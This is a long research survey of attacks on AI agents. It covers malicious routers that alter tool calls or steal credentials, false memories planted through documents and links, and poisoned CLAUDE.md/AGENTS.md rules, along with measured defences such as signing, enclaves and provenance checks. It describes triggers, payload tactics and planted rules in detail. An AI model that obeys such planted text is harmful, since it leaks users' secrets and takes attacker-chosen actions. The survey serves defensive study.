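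The router could instead change the response. The model writes a command to install the right library, and the router replaces the library's name with the name of a malicious one. The altered command is still in the correct format, so the agent runs it. This is not prompt injection, so training the model to resist injections can't help.

A router can also do harm without changing any messages, by keeping a copy of them. They may contain source code, passwords and access keys that the agent has read from the developer's files. The traffic would look the same to the developer whether or not the router kept a copy.

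A developer's usual checks can miss a router's change to a model's response, because public tests mostly check whether a program works. Luo and colleagues had a router alter one edit in otherwise correct bug fixes for Django, a popular web framework, so that each fix introduced a security weakness. In 69.0% of cases, the result passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test. On APPS, a collection of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened code.

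The effect extended beyond code. On ASB, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, the router misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still finished, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. The difference is plausible because an injection has to influence what the model writes, while a router can change the response afterward.

### How many routers misbehave

Those experiments used a router that the researchers controlled. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested routers on the market. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, executed every command that came back, and watched for suspicious effects. They also sent credentials through the routers and monitored those credentials for later use.

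| What happened | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| The router put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| The router hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues counted a router in the first row only if it had replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled, so the figures exclude harmless reformatting. One of the 28 paid routers was unsafe, so paying does not guarantee safety, but the sample is too small to tell whether paid routers are safer on average.

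One of the two routers with a known trigger altered nothing until it had handled 50 requests. The other interfered only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking the user and the project was written in Rust or Go. A short trial would have found nothing wrong with either. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* acknowledges that other routers may have had triggers its tests never set off, so the counts are minimums for this sample.

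The study's figures are not estimates for routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates dominated the free routers, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. A company that uses Amazon Bedrock can learn from the study what a router is able to do, but not how likely its own router is to do it.

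A later study of a different part of the market found no confirmed cases of injected code. In October 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays (another name for routers) that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The relays had to have an English interface, publish their prices and accept credit cards or PayPal. The researchers screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests over two rounds, reviewed the suspicious ones by hand and found them all harmless.

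This result does not contradict the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, in which about 2% of the tested routers injected code. If that rate held for all relays, about two in three random samples of 20 would contain no relay that injects code. Wu and colleagues would probably also have missed a relay that attacked only autonomous sessions, because they sent standalone requests, planted no secrets and ran none of the returned commands.

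In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls although the requests had forbidden them. One relay returned 24 of these. There were no such calls in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. The tool was a dummy, and the relays may have failed to pass on the restriction. Still, an application that disables a tool in its request should also refuse to run it.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens and three relays reported about 4,400. The relays may have added a hidden block of instructions to every request, which would explain a fixed surplus and mean that they were changing what the model read, though perhaps for innocent reasons. They could also have produced the same surplus by reporting false counts. One of the five charged for the extra tokens,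 and the researchers could not check the bills of the other four.

### Honest routers taken over

A router can be dangerous even if its operator is honest. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators used. Other people generated 100 million tokens with it, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A router operator who buys a cheap key of unknown origin may therefore give the key's real owner access to customers' conversations.

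The researchers also set up deliberately insecure relays on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Strangers found these decoys and connected them to working router services. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. The researchers could have altered commands in all of those sessions. In 401 of them, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval, so no one would have had a chance to reject an altered command.

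Those 440 sessions passed through the decoys, not the 428 routers in the main study. The 91% who had switched off approvals may not be typical of developers, because the sessions came from people whose requests happened to reach an insecure relay, where approvals would have mattered most.

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant open-source router, with over 240 million downloads from one software library alone. Two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public Python package library, and stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A company that hosted its own router instead of using a reseller could have installed one of these versions in a routine update.

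Accounts differ on how the attackers compromised LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks a build system into downloading an attacker's public package in place of a private one with the same name. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* traces it to a publishing token stolen through an earlier breach of Trivy, a security scanner. The stolen token seems the better explanation, because the malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's own name. Abutbul (2026), in *From Trivy to LiteLLM*, notes that the Trivy breach did not target language models. It affected them because their software goes through the same build and release systems as other software.

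According to Help Net Security, the malicious code had access to every request and response on the affected systems. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the incident as large-scale response tampering. The attackers could have rewritten commands, but the harm Fu and colleagues describe is theft.

Ordinary bugs can expose a router too. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers published details of a flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The router checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check did not cover nested fields. Fixed versions had been available since 9 August.

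### What the agent can check for itself

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that developers can install without help from a provider. A policy gate blocks downloads from sites, and installations of packages, that are not on an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how unusual it looks. A log records every request and response, which helps to trace the damage afterwards but prevents nothing. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the results for the first two, which come from commands that the researchers generated with scripts:

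| | Policy gate | Anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Altered commands caught | 100% | 89.0% |
| Swapped package names caught | 100% | 50.0% |
| Attacks behind a trigger caught | Not measured | 50.9% |
| Honest commands wrongly flagged | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The gate's perfect score depended on the attacker not knowing about it. The gate failed every time in a simple test with an attacker who did know and could, for example, put the malicious file on an approved site. The researchers recommend it only as a coarse filter. The score also depends on how developers build the gate, and one section of the paper describes a version that would miss a swapped package name because it checks sites but not packages.

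Even against an unsuspecting attacker, a false-positive rate of 1% is higher than it sounds, because altered calls are probably rare. The number of false alarms for each true one is:

(honest calls × false-positive rate) ÷ (altered calls × detection rate)

Suppose a router alters one call in 10,000. The gate catches it, but also blocks 1% of the 9,999 unaltered calls, raising about 100 false alarms for each altered call. Anomaly screening would raise about 750 false alarms for each altered command it caught. Tuning the screening to flag only 1% of unaltered calls would lower this to about 230, but it would miss more than half of the altered commands.

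A developer whose agent makes 500 calls a day would get about five false alarms from the gate daily and a true one every 20 days. Most people would soon start overriding the gate habitually. A longer list of approved sites would reduce the false alarms, since all of them in the test came from legitimate download sites missing from the list. But each added site is another place where an attacker might be able to put a file.

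Fu and colleagues tested defences on the complete coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, including ones that added faulty code, stole files or downloaded harmful content, and had a router insert each one into three real bug-fixing tasks. No agent blocked any of the inserted calls, regardless of how well the router disguised them or which of the tested permission settings was on.

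One of those settings, Claude Code's plan mode, is meant to be read-only, but it works by instructing the model, so it does not affect a call that the router adds after the model has finished. Other settings have a model review risky commands, but the review request goes through the same router, which can tamper with the verdict. The researchers left out Claude Code's default setting, in which a person approves actions, so the result does not apply to a developer who reads every command carefully.

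The developers might not have noticed anything wrong from the results either. With the simplest kind of insertion, Claude Code's success rate on the original tasks fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model it used.

Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code. A list of approved sites and packages stopped 31 to 44% of the malicious calls, far fewer than the gate in the earlier test, probably because many of the 400 calls wrote or edited files without downloading anything the list could check. A second model that reviewed each call stopped 39 to 64%. The researchers connected this reviewer directly to its provider to keep the router from interfering, an option many router customers lack.

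Between 9 and 53% of the calls that these defences blocked were legitimate. That share would be much higher in normal use, where attacks are rarer, because every run in the experiment contained one. Against the simplest kind of insertion, the approved list blocked 419 malicious and 231 legitimate calls over 1,200 runs. If only 12 of those runs had contained an attack, it would have blocked about four malicious calls and at least 231 legitimate ones. These rates are rough, because they come from three tasks and the researchers ran each combination once.

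### Signing what the model wrote

A gate or reviewer can check whether a command looks dangerous, but not whether the model wrote it. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses so that the recipient can detect changes, much as mail servers sign emails under the DKIM standard. Luo and colleagues built a working version, sign-c, in which the provider signs the parts of a response that the agent will act on, such as a tool's name and inputs. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent receives the response.

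Honest routers often reformat responses, which would invalidate a signature over the whole text, so sign-c first converts the important fields to a standard form. A hostile router might remove the signature and pass the response off as an ordinary unsigned one. The checking program therefore records which connections should carry signatures and rejects any unsigned response on them. The program also signs outgoing requests so that the provider can detect changes to them.

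In tests on a widely used open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time. It performed much better than any filter because it does not depend on assumptions about what an attack looks like.

The main obstacle to signing tool calls is that providers have to take part. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did. Some providers may see little reason to make it safer to buy their models from unauthorised resellers.

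Signing only the fields that the agent acts on also leaves the prose unprotected, so a router could still edit an email assistant's summary to say that a bill is due today. Signatures don't stop a router from copying secrets either. Luo and colleagues offer an optional encryption layer that hides everything except what the router needs to forward the message, but this again requires the provider's cooperation.

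A signature also proves only where a command came from. If a planted email causes the model to write a harmful command, the provider will sign it like any other. Wu and colleagues observe that even a signed token count could be wrong.

### Sealing the router

Xie and colleagues take a different approach, which does not need the provider. Their router, AEGIS, handles the conversation inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens there. It works as follows:

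1. The operator publishes the code that will run in the enclave. The user, or the user's coding agent, reviews it, builds it and stores a fingerprint of the result.
2. At the start of a session, the enclave's hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, with the fingerprint of the code that is actually running.
3. A program on the user's computer compares the two fingerprints. It sends nothing confidential unless they match.
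4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a list built into the reviewed code, and returns the response unchanged.

The rest of the router runs outside the enclave and manages accounts and billing. It receives usage figures but not the conversation text. The list of destinations is part of the reviewed code, so the operator also can't secretly forward requests to another reseller.

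Attacks that changed commands, swapped packages, copied secrets or activated on a trigger all worked against an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked all of them. AEGIS added about six milliseconds to a small request, nearly four of which the same software added even without an enclave. A model typically takes around a second to answer, so few users would notice the delay.

With AEGIS, the user has to trust the code and the hardware instead of the operator. An attestation shows which code is running but not whether it is harmless, so someone has to review it. At 851 lines, the core is short enough for this to be feasible. When the researchers planted ten flaws in a test version, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. They regard this as a pilot, not as proof that such reviews find every flaw.

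Xie and colleagues assume the enclave hardware is sound, although researchers have previously extracted secrets from some enclaves by measuring side effects of their activity. They also assume that the provider is honest and that no certificate authority has issued a false certificate in the provider's name. The operator's own provider keys remain outside the enclave, so an attacker who took over that part of the router could still steal them.

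The operator can also observe the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Models usually send their answers a piece at a time, and other researchers have reconstructed text from the lengths of the pieces. A router operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper because the operator handles all the traffic and can generate sample conversations to learn from. Padding every message to a standard size would hide the lengths, but AEGIS does not yet do this.

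AEGIS depends on adoption by router operators, rather than by providers as signed responses do. A company that runs a router for its own staff could adopt it immediately. A reseller who makes money from customers' credentials has no reason to, and a user who insists on attestation would have to find another router or pay the provider's price for a direct connection.

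## False entries planted in an assistant's memory

If an assistant saves something an attacker wrote, it loads that text from its own storage in later sessions. The attack can then continue even after the user deletes the hostile email, removes the tool server or changes routers, which would usually end it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a saved note about a pirate accent, although the user had to ask for the note. Many assistants now save and load memories automatically, and in 2026 several research groups measured how often a planted entry gets into memory and what it does once saved.

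### From one session to many

Web security has a similar distinction in cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website delivers the attacker's script to someone else's browser. In reflected cross-site scripting, the script is part of a link. The site copies it into the page it returns, and the script runs once, for the person who followed the link. In stored cross-site scripting, the site saves the script, for example inside a comment, and sends it to everyone who later opens the page, without further action by the attacker.

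An ordinary indirect injection resembles reflected cross-site scripting. For example, a supplier's email may contain an instruction to put its payment reminder first in the morning summary. This affects only that summary unless the assistant retrieves the email again. If the email instead gets the assistant to save a note that this supplier's reminders are urgent, the attack resembles stored cross-site scripting, because later summaries may follow the note even after the user deletes the email.

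Saving the text can also give it more authority. The model received the email as tool output, but it later receives the note as stored information about the user, and some applications put such notes in the system prompt.

Unlike a stored script, which usually reaches many visitors, a false memory usually affects one user many times. Websites can also reliably stop stored scripts from running by encoding saved comments so that the browser displays them as text. Language models have no equivalent defense, for the same reasons that prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection.

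### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed study of the whole process. Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz worked on both this study and the 2023 demonstrations. In the 2026 study, the attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant about, can't read or edit the memory, and takes no part in later conversations.

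The user's input U consists of a question and the document. M is the set of saved memories, and W is whatever decides what to write. After the first session, the memory is:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

The symbol ∪ means that the new entries join the old ones. In a later session the user provides a new input, U′. R selects memories that seem relevant to it, and G, the language model, generates the response y:

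y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The hostile document was part of U and does not appear in the second equation, so it can affect y only through M′. The attack therefore works only if W writes the false memory, R selects it for the new question, and G acts on it.

The researchers tested two designs for W. In one, the model that answers the user also saves entries by calling a memory tool, as in ChatGPT. In the other, a separate memory manager with its own model reads the conversation and extracts what seems worth keeping, as in Mem0, an open-source memory system. A memory manager is harder to attack because the assistant must first repeat the false claim in its answer, and the manager must then extract it.

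### How often assistants saved the false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each made up of a genuine document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, and a false memory for the attacker to plant. The memory was meant to change what the assistant said in 500 pairs, for example through an invented health condition or favourite brand, and what an agent did in the other 200. A saved entry counted only if a judge model classified it as keeping the attacker's meaning.

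| Model | Conversation, memory tool | Conversation, manager | Agent actions, memory tool | Agent actions, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

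(The paper's appendix gives DeepSeek's first figure as 82.2%.)

These rates are for a strong payload. With a simpler one from earlier work, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 4.2% of the conversation cases, while DeepSeek still saved it in 79%. GPT-5.5 also saved far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which presents documents and memory tools differently. Some of the apparent differences between models are therefore due to the applications they run in.

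Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best on agent actions. The payload used for the table succeeded on 13 of 200 pairs. The paper also mentions only 15 successful injections, which seems to count every pair on which at least one of several payloads worked. Claude often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction, whereas the other models mostly ignored the instruction without comment. In some runs, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 recognised the attack in their private reasoning but did not mention it in the answer. Silently ignoring the instruction protects the memory, but the user doesn't learn that the document is hostile.

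The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false memories, and Kimi saved 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the results show that the attack can also work on real products, but not that it usually works on Claude.

### What the planted memories did later

The attack planted few false memories in Claude, which would have made its later behaviour hard to measure. So for the next stage, the researchers put 400 false memories into storage themselves and started new conversations without the hostile document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory. The table shows the range across the six models.

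| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation: memory used | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent actions: memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent actions: memory used | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The paper's headline figure of 60–89% is described in the introduction as the rate at which agents retrieved the planted memories, but in the abstract as the share of retrieved memories that led to the action the attacker wanted. The results support the abstract, since retrieval for related agent tasks was 94–98%. The headline figure covers only related tasks. Across related and unrelated tasks together, the agents used the memory 33–53% of the time.

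Pulipaka and colleagues say relatedness has a large effect because a planted memory looks like context a helpful assistant should use. An assistant that remembers an allergy should consider it when suggesting a restaurant. If the allergy is invented, the model does the same, and nothing in the request suggests that it shouldn't.

Memories meant to leak private data were among the hardest to get an assistant to save. Once they were saved, though, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind, in 44 to 67% of cases depending on the model. Models seem more likely to reject such an instruction in a document than in their own memory, so if a false entry is saved, little may stop the model from acting on it later.

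### Multiplying the stages

The chance that a hostile document eventually changes the assistant's behaviour is the product of three rates:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given that it was written) × P(used, given that it was retrieved)

The researchers tested GPT-5.5, with a memory manager choosing what to retrieve, on 100 conversations, each with a related later question. The assistant saved all 100 false memories. The manager retrieved 95 of them, and the model used 58, which is 61.1% of those retrieved and 58% of those saved.

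Each rate has to count only the cases that passed the previous stage. Taking the last rate as 58 out of 100 and multiplying it by 0.95 would give 55%, because the five retrieval failures would be counted twice.

Across the five models with complete results, the end-to-end rate for related conversations ranged from 41.0% for GPT-5.4 to 73.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models saved nearly the same share of false memories in this test (94% and 92%), but Gemini used 83% of those it retrieved, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4. Ranking the models by write rate alone would therefore have been misleading. For agent actions, the end-to-end rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude, which saved, retrieved and acted on three false memories, to 66.0%.

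With questions unrelated to the planted memory, the end-to-end rate was at most 1% for conversations and 5% for agent actions. The real risk thus depends heavily on whether the user later brings up the subject, which the attacker doesn't control. A memory about how to send email will become relevant sooner than one about vacuum cleaners.

Some products, including ChatGPT, load every memory into the context, so they have no retrieval step that could fail. Loading every memory changed the rates for related conversations only modestly, to between 41 and 80%. For unrelated agent tasks, it raised the highest rate from 5 to 11%.

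### Why other studies report different rates

Three other groups studied the same process in 2026 with different memory systems and different ways of counting.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack they call GhostWriter on a simulated office assistant. They combined five memory systems with four models, filled each memory with a simulated work week, and sent hostile emails and calendar invitations in 16 scenarios. A typical email falsely claimed that a colleague's address had changed.

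*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, and compares two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same model. It identifies four ways outside text gets into memory: an explicit instruction to save something, a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, a summary the agent writes when its context fills up, and a reusable skill it writes after finishing a task.

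In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 155 long sequences of tasks, testing five memory systems. They added the payload to one tool result, then let the agent keep working, with each session adding to its memory.

| Study | What it compared | False entry saved | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models, two ways of writing | 5.5–99.8% | 41.0–73.9% of hostile documents, for related conversations |
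| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, four models | About 98% on average | About 60% of retrieved entries |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and HERMES on one model | 34% and 67% | 17% and 65% of saved entries |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, ordinary payload | 61–99% | 8–21% of all later tasks |

The percentages in the last column are shares of different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Yang and colleagues count every later task, including those for which the false memory was irrelevant, which is one reason their figures are lowest. The write rate in the GhostWriter tests is high because most of those memory systems save almost everything they process. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of memory tools, the model first had to choose to save something.

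Because OpenClaw and HERMES ran on the same model, the gap between them must come from how the agents handle memory. HERMES saves more readily, summarises sooner and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. HERMES's habits help an agent remember, but they also make it easier to poison. The difference in write rates was largest for false statements written to look like useful facts, which OpenClaw saved 8% of the time and HERMES 65%. Multiplying the write rate by the later effect for each attack type and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

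An attack's success also depends on how the system stores memories. Graphiti, one of the systems in MemoryDojo, saved the planted text nearly every time, but it returns short facts about how things are related instead of the original text. In one case the researchers inspected, the full instruction was in storage but missing from the returned facts. ExpeL, which saves records of past tasks as examples to learn from, was the least affected by GhostWriter but by far the most vulnerable to an ordinary prompt injection, which worked 92% of the time.

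Yang and colleagues also tested memories already filled with harmless material from about 50 earlier conversations. The planted instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It had no effect with the Letta memory system, which had been the most affected when the memory started empty. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to someone who has used an assistant for a year. But the risk adds up over many tasks. With Memora, the instruction affected 5.3% of later tasks but took effect at least once in 45% of the task sequences.

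### Companies that plant recommendations

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. The best evidence that others are trying to plant memories comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security team spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. The team found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, instructing an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it.

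The companies hid most of these prompts behind website buttons offering an AI summary of the page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Promoters of free software for adding such buttons marketed it as a way to get noticed by AI assistants.

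Microsoft's report is good evidence of attempts but not of their effects. Microsoft counted links, not saved memories or changed recommendations, and found that the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. The report's most alarming case, in which a company commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice, is hypothetical.

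The method also falls between direct and indirect injection, like the pasted article in OpenAI's example. The company wrote the text, but it arrives in the user's message, with the user's authority. Training a model to distrust documents and tool results would not help. The application could still treat text from a link as outside content and prevent it from triggering memory saves.

Dash and colleagues also cite memory attacks on Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock as real-world incidents. Both were demonstrations by security researchers. They show that commercial systems were vulnerable, but not that criminals had exploited them.

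### Screening what goes in

*The Price of Safety* (2026) classifies defences by whether they act when the assistant writes a memory, when it reads one, or just before the memory affects a decision. Stopping a false entry from being written is attractive because it leaves nothing to clean up.

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories just because a document contains an instruction to do so. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a short warning in the system prompt barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false conversation memories. A longer warning, refined through repeated testing, reduced this to 1.2%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 15.2%. The same adaptive attack raised the rate on Kimi K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6%. When the short warning was combined with markers around the document, Kimi saved 3.0% under adaptive attack, but DeepSeek still saved 56.4%.

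The warnings did little harm to ordinary use. When users directly asked the assistants to remember something, the assistants saved an entry in all but one of 840 cases, and about 95% of the entries kept the user's meaning. But none of those requests involved a document, so the test could not show whether the warnings would interfere when someone uploads a contract and asks the assistant to remember the renewal date.

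As with poisoned documents, scanning the text for instructions works poorly when the attacker states something false instead of giving an order. Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection in their hostile emails, and it caught 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely described a false fact or made a request. Dash and colleagues found the same pattern in four detectors, the best of which caught 84% of the more explicit attacks and 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks did little to improve them overall.

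Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested an attack that added false statements to an assistant's memory, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. A screening system that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections let through all 360 false statements. They made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that better screening of the text alone would not help, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one, and a screening system could tell them apart only if it already had the correct answer.

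AM-Sentry, a defence proposed by Torres and colleagues, also considers the sender and the possible consequences. In its strictest form, a model scores each candidate memory on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and how trustworthy its source is. Fixed rules turn the scores into a decision, and a second model checks for signs that the candidate memory has manipulated the first model. With three of the four models, this reduced the share of hostile entries accepted to an average of 15%. With Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the checklist poorly, 77% were still accepted.

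AM-Sentry then screens memories again when the assistant retrieves them, dropping those that contain instructions or unverifiable outside claims. With both checks, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama. The checks reduced usefulness only slightly. On one memory system, the score for matching a reference answer fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models. But the researchers chose the scoring weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence and could write their emails with the checklist in mind.

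### Keeping track of where an entry came from

A memory's text may not show that it is false, so several defences record where the memory came from (its provenance), much as an application can label retrieved passages with their source.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains how an agent can lose the record of where a memory came from. For example, an agent might read a web page about backups and save its own summary. When the user asks about backups weeks later, the agent finds a note in its own words with no sign that it came from a stranger's page. The paper calls this laundering, and proposes attaching the origin when the agent first writes the entry and keeping it through every later summary. Under this scheme, an entry gains authority only if the user approves the particular action or two independent trusted sources support the entry, and two copies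 of the same web page don't count as independent.

The defense in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) stores a memory's origin separately from its text, in records that the platform maintains, and checks those records before the agent acts. A label in the text would be less secure because the model that writes the summary could drop or change it.

An application can also use provenance to rank memories during retrieval. Karunanidhi tested a system that gives each memory a score of a × similarity + b × trust, where a and b are fixed weights. Suppose an untrusted memory has similarity s₁ and trust t₁, and a trusted one has s₂ and t₂. The untrusted memory ranks higher when:

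s₁ − s₂ > (b / a) × (t₂ − t₁)

At the system's default settings, the right-hand side was 0.175. The false statements gained about 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the user's questions, which was more than the trust score could offset. The defence had no statistically detectable effect.

Karunanidhi then increased the weight on trust. An untrusted memory now lost 0.245 points, while perfect similarity added only 0.45, so it needed a similarity lead of about 0.54 to outrank a trusted memory. Accuracy recovered from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of the evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. This is a serious problem for an email assistant, because nearly everything it needs to know comes from other people. Karunanidhi, who works for the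 company that develops the system, concludes that no weight would work well. He suggests reserving some places in the results for each kind of source, but has not built this.

### Asking before acting

Provenance may be more useful for deciding what an assistant can do with a memory than for deciding whether to show it. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani tested this on six recent models in November 2026. Each model played an office assistant handling payments and reports for 20 invented companies over 60 simulated sessions. It received 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier, and later got requests that depended on them.

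Without a defence, the planted items caused a wrong action 2% of the time with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. The difference arose mostly because Llama saved every planted item when reading the documents, while Haiku saved very few.

Showing each memory's origin to the model, without enforcing anything, lowered the rate to 0 or 1% for four models. The rate was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When a trusted and an untrusted memory were both available, all six models used the trusted one. The remaining failures occurred when no trusted memory was available.

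In the enforced version, the application refused to let an untrusted memory start an action. If a payment depended on an untrusted memory, the application showed the user the source and asked for confirmation. With these checks, no planted item succeeded on five of the models. About 5% succeeded on Llama, all because the simulated user approved one in ten false values. When the simulated user approved half of the false values, the success rate on Llama rose to 15%.

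When nobody was attacking, every model using the enforced version handled 86% of requests correctly without asking the user anything, compared with 89 to 100% with no defence. A real supplier does sometimes send new bank details by email, and the assistant had to ask the user one question about each such fact before relying on it. This seems reasonable for payments, but would be less so for an assistant that has to ask about every restaurant a friend recommends.

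Showing the labels without enforcing them was less safe, and for most models it also lowered unprompted completions more, by up to 30 points. Without enforcement, the application could merge a fact from the user with one from an email. The merged entry took the lower trust level and expired after 20 sessions, so the assistant had to ask the user for the same information again. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted entries.

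These results probably overstate the protection. The planted texts were simple and not adapted to the defence, and the simulated user always recognised a correct value. A real user who sees an unfamiliar account number may have no way to check it except by calling the supplier. Motwani also assumes that the attacker can't write in the user's messages. The pre-filled links found by Microsoft put the attacker's text in the message box, so an application that treats everything there as the user's words would label that text as trusted.

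Provenance also helps to find what needs deleting after an attack. Microsoft advises people to look through their saved memories and remove any they don't recognise, but a planted entry may have spread by then. When an agent acts on a false memory, it may save a record of what it did that repeats the false instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies with all five memory systems. Among later sessions that retrieved planted text, at least some of that text came from copies in 18 to 40% of sessions with the ordinary payload, and in 37 to 63% with payloads tailored to the memory system. Deleting the original entry would leave these copies in place. Motwani's enforced version can remove everything that a hostile source influenced, but only if the record of that source has survived the agent's note-taking.

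## Poisoned instruction files in coding agents

Coding agents keep much of their persistent state in plain-text files that the user can open and edit. If an attacker adds a sentence to one of these files, the agent may follow it in every later session that loads the file. Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how easily a hostile document can make an agent change such a file, but attackers can often change it without the agent.

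### Files the agent reads before it starts work

Developers use instruction files to record what they would otherwise have to repeat in every session, such as how to test the program and which naming conventions to follow. Claude Code reads files named CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads files named AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads these files before doing any work, starting with the developer's global file and then the project's. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the files from the folder where the developer starts it and from every folder above. It loads a subfolder's file only when it works on something in that subfolder. It also keeps notes that the model writes based on the developer's corrections.

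Other files enter the context only if the agent opens them. For example, a developer might use CLAUDE.md to tell the agent to check a list of preferred libraries before recommending one.

Coding agents give the text in these files the user's authority because the user is supposed to have written it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, a coding assistant should follow a project's instruction files. Anthropic's documentation describes the files in a developer's home folder as "files you wrote yourself", and Claude Code trusts them like any other personal setting.

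This assumption often fails. Teams share a project's CLAUDE.md along with its code, so anyone who can change the project can change the agent's instructions. Developers also copy popular instruction files from public repositories and may not read every line.

### Three planted rules

In July 2026, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested what happens once a hostile rule is in such a file. They created a workspace for an invented software engineer, with folders for coding and personal finance, and ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They put each rule in a file where it might plausibly appear:

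- A rule in the coding folder's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, required new Python files to include code that reads the user's private login key and prints it.
- A rule in a file of coding preferences, which the agent had to choose to open, called for an old version of a software package with known security flaws.
- A rule in a general behaviour file, which the agent also had to open, called for recommending a particular credit card in answer to any question about money.

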